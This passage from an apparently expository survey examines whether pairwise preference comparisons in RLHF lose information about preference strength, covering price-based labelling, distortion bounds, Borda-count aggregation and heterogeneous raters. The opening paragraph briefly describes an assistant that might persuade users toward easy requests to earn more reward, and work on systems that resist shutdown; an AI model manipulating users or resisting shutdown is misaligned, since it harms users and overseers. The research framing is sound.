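Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think gaps in preferences are better used to keep an assistant from preferring some tasks to others. If an assistant tries to maximise its total reward over all tasks, and easy requests bring more reward, it has an incentive to persuade the user to make easy requests. Suppose instead that it has complete preferences about how to do each task, but no preference between histories in which the user asks for different things. It would still try to find the best hotel when asked for one, but it would have no reliable tendency to influence what the user asks for next. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues adapted this idea from Thornley's work on systems that don't resist being shut down, and they say it is unclear how to build such preferences into a system at scale.

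## Do comparisons leave out information that training needs?

Even if a developer has complete and consistent preferences and never makes a mistake when comparing two answers, the comparisons may not contain enough information for training. Training that improves some of a model's answers can make others worse, and a comparison between two answers to one question doesn't show how much the choice between them matters.

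### Agreeing on every answer but not on the model

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that this gap can make it impossible to find the best model. Suppose two models differ on only two prompts, and Ann and Ben agree that Model 1 answers the first better and Model 2 answers the second better. Ann prefers Model 1 overall because she cares more about the first prompt, while Ben prefers Model 2 because he cares more about the second. Their comparisons of the answers are identical, so an algorithm that uses only comparisons must pick the same model for both of them, and it will be wrong for one. More comparisons of this kind won't help, because Ann and Ben would also agree about every other pair of answers. The same problem arises with a single developer, whose preferences might match either Ann's or Ben's.

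Whitfill and Slocum give an example with three prompts. On one prompt, the first model corrects a dangerous error in medical advice, which is worth 100. The second model improves the style of the answers to the remaining two, which is worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but the first adds more value in total, 100 compared with 0.4.

The dilemma arises only if training can't produce a model with all three improvements. To check whether real training involves trade-offs, Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples during a run of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). The overall loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Some of these increases may have come from ordinary noise in training rather than from trade-offs with other examples.

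The proof covers only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. A developer could ask Ann which of the two improvements matters more, and her reply would settle the question without any numbers. Bowling and colleagues' rule about margins implies that choices between coin flips would also reveal the relative sizes of the improvements. So training needs the answer to a question that spans several prompts, but that answer doesn't have to be a number. The most direct question would be which model is better overall, but Whitfill and Slocum say a labeller might take weeks to choose between GPT-4o and Grok 3.

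RLHF uses the Bradley-Terry model to infer numerical rewards from how often people choose one answer over another. Suppose people prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to one with it 99% of the time, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice equally often. The inferred reward gap is log(99/1), or about 4.6, in both cases, so training gives the two corrections equal weight.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

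Whitfill and Slocum propose showing labellers two answers and asking how much they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. A price of $5 means five times as much as a price of $1, which need not be true of marks out of 5. If w is the price of moving from answer y to answer y′, the reward model minimises

Σ [ r̂(x, y′) − r̂(x, y) − w ]².

They also adapt DPO to fit the prices directly, without a separate reward model. They divide each labeller's prices by their standard deviation so that people who spend more freely don't count for more. They prove that with enough data, the method always finds the best model available. The proof assumes that people state their prices accurately and that an extra dollar is worth the same to them however much they have already spent.

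Five labellers gave prices for more than 25,000 pairs of chatbot answers. They reported that pricing a pair took 6% to 10% longer than choosing between the answers. One price was 6.34, for getting a full answer to a question about data structures instead of a spreadsheet error message. Another was 0.13, for a slightly more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family". Because labellers still see the two answers side by side, the method avoids much of what Christiano dislikes about rating an action in isolation.

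In the most direct test, labellers judged pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a person to compare the models as a whole. They chose the better answer to each prompt, priced the difference, and then said which model they preferred overall. Ordinary DPO, which uses only the comparisons, favoured the preferred model in 83.3% of 401 trials, and the version trained on prices did so in 90.3%. The two methods disagreed in 48 trials. The published percentages imply that the labeller was indifferent between the models in 12 of these, and that prices gave the right result in 32 of the other 36. One weakness is that some labellers may have reached their overall verdict by adding up their own prices.

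Whitfill and Slocum also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on simulated judgments, treating another reward model's scores as the truth. Training on the exact gap between two answers' scores gave an average true reward 50% higher than training only on which answer scored higher. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found the opposite on robot tasks, so the benefit of exact numbers probably depends on how easily a network can fit them.

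With real prices and full training, the gains were smaller.

| Measure | DPO on comparisons | DPO on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, classified the pairs as differing in substance or style. Using prices shifted the trained model's successes from style to substance without making it right more often, as the theory predicts. Both versions of the model lost at least 94% of the time on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, so the difference between their results there is weak evidence.

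Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the prices contradict the Bradley-Terry model, because the distribution of prices has a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic curve. But the logistic curve in that model describes the errors people make about a given pair, not how the gaps vary from one pair to another, so this observation doesn't refute the model.

### Whether people can state such prices

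Five labellers are too few to show how prices vary across a population. The labellers also didn't have to pay, and people may name higher prices when the money is imaginary. If a labeller doubled every price, dividing by the standard deviation would undo the error. Errors that change the proportions between prices are more serious, because the method depends on those proportions.

Surveys about environmental damage give some reason to worry. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 2010) reports a 1992 study in which researchers asked separate groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The average for the largest number of birds was only 10% higher than for the smallest, although there were a hundred times as many birds. Economists call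 this *scope insensitivity* or *scope neglect*.

Something similar could happen with an AI system's answers. In the medical example, the correction is worth 500 times as much as one improvement in style. If labellers value it at only 25 times as much, a model that makes 26 improvements in style will look better than one that corrects the advice.

Economists disagree about how general the bird result is. The oil company Exxon held the original copyright to the bird study. Defenders of such surveys accept that scope neglect happens but argue that good design can usually prevent it. *Contingent Valuation Surveys* counts more than 30 tests with independent samples, in reply to critics who had claimed there were few. *Diagnosing insensitivity to scope in contingent valuation* reports a survey of Norwegians about oil spills of four sizes in the Arctic. The baseline result was ambiguous, and differences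 were statistically clear only when a very large spill was involved.

The labellers' task is easier in one respect, because a labeller prices many pairs in a row and can keep later prices in proportion to earlier ones, whereas each group in the bird study saw only one number of birds. Whitfill and Slocum suggest studying a fixed budget for all the pairs, which would further encourage proportionate prices because spending more on one improvement would leave less for the others.

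According to *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026), people often find it easier to say whether a preference is strong or weak than to state an exact value, and many datasets already record this. The paper treats a preference as "strong" if its utility gap exceeds a fixed threshold. These labels might be enough to separate dangerous advice from a spelling mistake, but the developer still has to turn them into numbers. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) spaces the levels equally by default, so a preference of strength 3 gets three times the margin of a preference of strength 1. A handful of equally spaced levels can't represent a 500-fold difference.

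### Good strategies that lose most comparisons

Comparisons can also hide the value of a strategy that is rarely the best but seldom goes badly wrong. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) assume that a language model has a set of strategies for answering questions, and that further training only changes which strategy it uses for which questions. The model can't always identify in advance which strategy suits a question, so it must use the same one for many questions. This example is modeled on one in the paper, with illustrative numbers for the utility of each answer.

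| Question | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

C has the highest average, although it is not the best strategy on any single question. A wins four of its six comparisons and C wins only three, so a reward model that does not distinguish between the questions ranks A first. The comparison game doesn't help, because A also wins it by beating both B and C on two of the three questions.

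Zhao and colleagues think this explains why RLHF has been less successful at teaching models to reason. Reasoning models often *backtrack*, which means they stop, recheck a step and try another approach. The researchers found that the vast majority of backtracking by one such model, DeepSeek R1, on maths and logic problems served no purpose. But a model can't predict when backtracking will be useful. Suppose a direct strategy solves 70 problems out of 100, and a strategy with backtracking solves the same 70 and another 25. A judge who prefers the shorter of two correct solutions will choose the direct strategy on the 70 problems that both solve, and backtracking on the other 25. Training on these choices produces a model that uses the direct strategy and solves 70 problems, when it could have solved 95.

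To test whether judges have this preference, Zhao and colleagues took 50 problems and found two correct solutions to each, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, as the judge, chose the direct solution in a substantial majority of cases. This supports only part of the argument, because no people took part and the judge never saw a case where only the solution with backtracking was correct. Maths also doesn't need comparisons, since a program can check the answers. Zhao and colleagues are more concerned about tasks such as research and trip planning, where people have to judge the result. For example, an agent that checks every connection twice when booking a holiday will seem slow on most bookings but prevent a missed flight on a few.

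Their main theorem concerns *distortion*, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility a method achieves. If a model has m strategies and far more possible questions, any algorithm that learns only from comparisons has a distortion of at least the order of √m, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons.

A standard construction from voting theory, which the proof adapts, shows where the square root comes from. Suppose there are 100 strategies and ten equally common kinds of question, which the model can't tell apart. Each kind has a different favourite strategy. Nothing in the comparisons distinguishes the ten favourites, so the safest policy is to use each of them a tenth of the time. Now suppose that for one kind of question the favourite is worth 1 and every other strategy 0, while for the other nine kinds every strategy is worth about 0.01.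 Always using the important favourite gives an average utility of

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109.

Using it a tenth of the time gives 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019, which is lower by a factor of 5.7. With 10,000 strategies and 100 kinds of question, the same construction gives a factor of about 51. These are worst cases. The theorem guarantees that the algorithm does badly for some goal, but doesn't show that it does badly for people's actual goals.

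Zhao and colleagues suggest several remedies. One is to let judges call a tie unless one answer is significantly better. In the example with 100 problems, backtracking would then win by 25 to 0. Allowing ties works best when success is close to all or nothing. Another remedy is to tell judges to reward backtracking, but a developer can do this only after finding out that it helps.

The most general remedy is to collect some numerical judgments as well. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method, Acceptable Range Voting, that keeps distortion below a constant using a number of numerical queries proportional to (log m)², where m is the number of strategies. A judge first states the value of the best strategy for a question. Because the comparisons have already ranked the other strategies, a binary search can find where the value falls below half of the best, below a quarter, and so on. There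 are about log₂ m such points, and each takes about log₂ m queries to find. One question therefore needs roughly 49 queries with 100 strategies and 196 with 10,000, so the method needs far fewer queries than rating every strategy only when there are many strategies. The judge must also use the same scale for every question, which is the difficulty comparisons were meant to avoid. Zhao and colleagues say that designing and calibrating such queries remains an open problem.

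### Reading strength from people's errors

Both impossibility results assume that each person always gives the same answer. Defenders of RLHF can reply that real choices vary, and that this variation reveals preference strength. If Ann chooses the better answer 95% of the time on the first prompt and 60% of the time on the second, the Bradley-Terry gaps are about 2.9 and 0.4. An algorithm could then infer that she prefers Model 1. Ben's percentages would differ, so his data would no longer match hers.

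Zhao and colleagues accept this reply if errors depend consistently on the difference in utility and the developer knows how, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. The spelling mistake violates this assumption because people notice it easily whether or not it matters.

Even knowing how people's choices depend on the value of the answers may not be enough. Suppose the chance of choosing an answer worth u over one worth v is u/(u + v). Two-thirds of the time, people will then choose an answer worth 1 over one worth 0.5, and they will choose an answer worth 0.02 over one worth 0.01 just as often. We can learn the ratio of the two values from these choices, but not which question has more at stake. Zhao and colleagues prove that under this rule distortion can grow in proportion to m, which is worse than √m. Their bound is higher partly because it allows some questions to matter much more than others.

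People's answers also vary for reasons unrelated to the strength of their preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some answers express stable preferences, some express weak preferences that people partly form while answering, and some express no preference. If a tenth of all answers are random clicks, agreement can't exceed 95% and the inferred gap can't exceed 2.9, however large the improvement is.

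Whitfill and Slocum add that real datasets usually contain only one comparison for each pair, which can't show how often people would choose each answer. This matters less because a reward model also learns from similar pairs. For example, thousands of comparisons that each involve a spelling mistake show how often people reject spelling mistakes. *ResponseRank* (2025) observes that a Bradley-Terry model can learn a lot about distances from comparisons alone. The paper also uses other clues to how strong a preference is, such as how long people take to answer. Response times have a similar flaw to error rates, though, because a spelling mistake is quick as well as easy to spot.

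### Averages over people who disagree

When many people supply the comparisons, the missing information about the strength of preferences also affects whose preferences count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies *hidden context*, which is anything that influences people's judgments but that the reward model can't see, such as who is answering. The paper proves that the reward model in RLHF uses Borda count, the ranking by average win rate described earlier, to combine judgments made in different contexts.

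Their example is a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. It can mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. Suppose 20% of users have low incomes and gain 10 units of utility from hearing about the grant, while the other 80% lose 0.1 because the information is irrelevant to them. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by

0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 1.92.

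But if everyone simply chooses the answer they like better, 80% vote against mentioning it, and RLHF trains the chatbot to leave it out.

Borda count replaces each person's utility for an answer with its rank among the alternatives, so someone who desperately needs an answer has no more influence than someone who slightly prefers it. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this can also be an advantage, because letting the people with the most extreme preferences decide everything would be dangerous. They prove that Borda count and average utility give the same ranking if people's deviations from the average are independent across answers and follow the same reasonably ordinary distribution for each one. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition because opinions about it vary far more than opinions about most advice. They also prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking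 by average utility from error-free comparisons, even with unlimited data.

Under Borda count, raters can also get a result they prefer by misreporting their rankings. In the earlier example, 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, so B comes first with an average win rate of 70%. If the larger group falsely reports A, C, B, then B's average win rate falls to 40% and A comes first.

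Comparisons can also overvalue a compromise, whereas in the table of strategies above they undervalued one. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) describes three equal groups of people who judge summaries. One group gives long summaries a utility of 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. Another gives short summaries 4, medium ones 1 and long ones 0. The third gives medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, against 1 for medium ones. If each group makes Bradley-Terry errors, medium summaries still win 50.3% of their comparisons with either alternative, so DPO favours them. A developer who sees only the comparisons can't tell which kind of error has occurred.

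A partial remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer and to penalise answers with a wide range. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time, compared with 13.4% for the most cautious version of their method. That version was slightly less accurate in judging helpfulness, at 66.2% compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The method can detect that people or criteria conflict, but it doesn't show how strong each preference is.

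### How much average utility the methods can lose

Errors in individual choices can make these problems less severe. In the Pell Grant example, a student who loses only 0.1 utility from hearing about the grant is close to indifferent, so under the Bradley-Terry model that student will choose the answer that mentions it 47.5% of the time. Low-income students almost always choose that answer. Overall, the answer that mentions the grant wins about 58% of comparisons, so RLHF now gets the right result.

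Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how far this effect can be relied on. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, which settles by assumption how one person's scale compares with another's. A person prefers x to y with probability logistic(β·(u(x) − u(y))), so a higher β means fewer errors. If each person makes a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

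D = (β/2)·(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β)

when there are many possible answers. Nash learning, which trains a policy to win comparisons, achieves exactly this figure. If there is no limit on how far the policy may drift from the original system, RLHF's distortion is at most D².

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee (Nash learning) | Upper limit for RLHF without a drift limit |
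|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantees become weaker as people become more accurate, because their errors then reveal less about strength.

The lower bound comes from a case in which the comparisons contain no useful information. With β at 5, suppose 9.2% of people value one special answer at 1 and the others at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.04. The minority's strong preference balances the majority's weak one, so every pair of answers splits people evenly. No method can find the special answer except by luck, even though its average utility is 0.092 and that of each other answer is 0.036. If the same person made each comparison many times, that person's utilities could be worked out from the error rates, and the problem would disappear.

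RLHF can do much worse when training limits how far the policy can drift from the original system. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion can then grow exponentially with β. Their construction has three answers, a, b and c, and nearly all the comparisons involve c. With β at 10, suppose one person in 5,000 values b at 1 and the other two answers at 0, while everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Both a and b almost always lose to c, but b beats it in about 25 comparisons out of 100,000 and a in about 22, so the reward model scores b above a. If the original system almost never produces c, the limit on drift leaves only a and b as options, and training makes the policy produce b. Yet the average utility of a is 500 times that of b, and people asked to compare the two directly would choose a over b 73% of the time.

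Nash learning avoids this failure because it uses the direct comparison between a and b. The example requires that the answers people compare differ greatly from those the original system produces. Gölz and colleagues do not determine how badly RLHF can do when the two sets of answers match, as they roughly would if a developer collected comparisons of the system's own answers.

The guarantee for Nash learning covers the average over all users. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that it doesn't extend to subgroups, so a policy can meet it while serving one group badly. Training a separate policy for every combination of K overlapping groups could mean solving up to 2^K learning problems, with little data for each.

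A developer might instead want a model to give each answer in proportion to the share of people who like it best. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, note that pairwise comparisons don't determine those shares either. Every pair splits evenly if half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, but also if half ranks them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. A is the favourite of half the people in the first population and of nobody in the second. Kim and colleagues work out which shares are compatible with the comparisons and choose a policy close to them.

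Recording which answers came from the same person would supply some of the missing information. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person can't identify how preferences are distributed across the population, but two per person can under mild conditions. Shirali and colleagues use two comparisons per person to correct DPO approximately. An exact correction is harder. They prove that even when every type of user answers every comparison, a DPO-style method that reliably finds the best policy can learn only from the comparisons on which all types agree. Using the rest of the data requires a separate reward model for each type, which takes more compute and storage.
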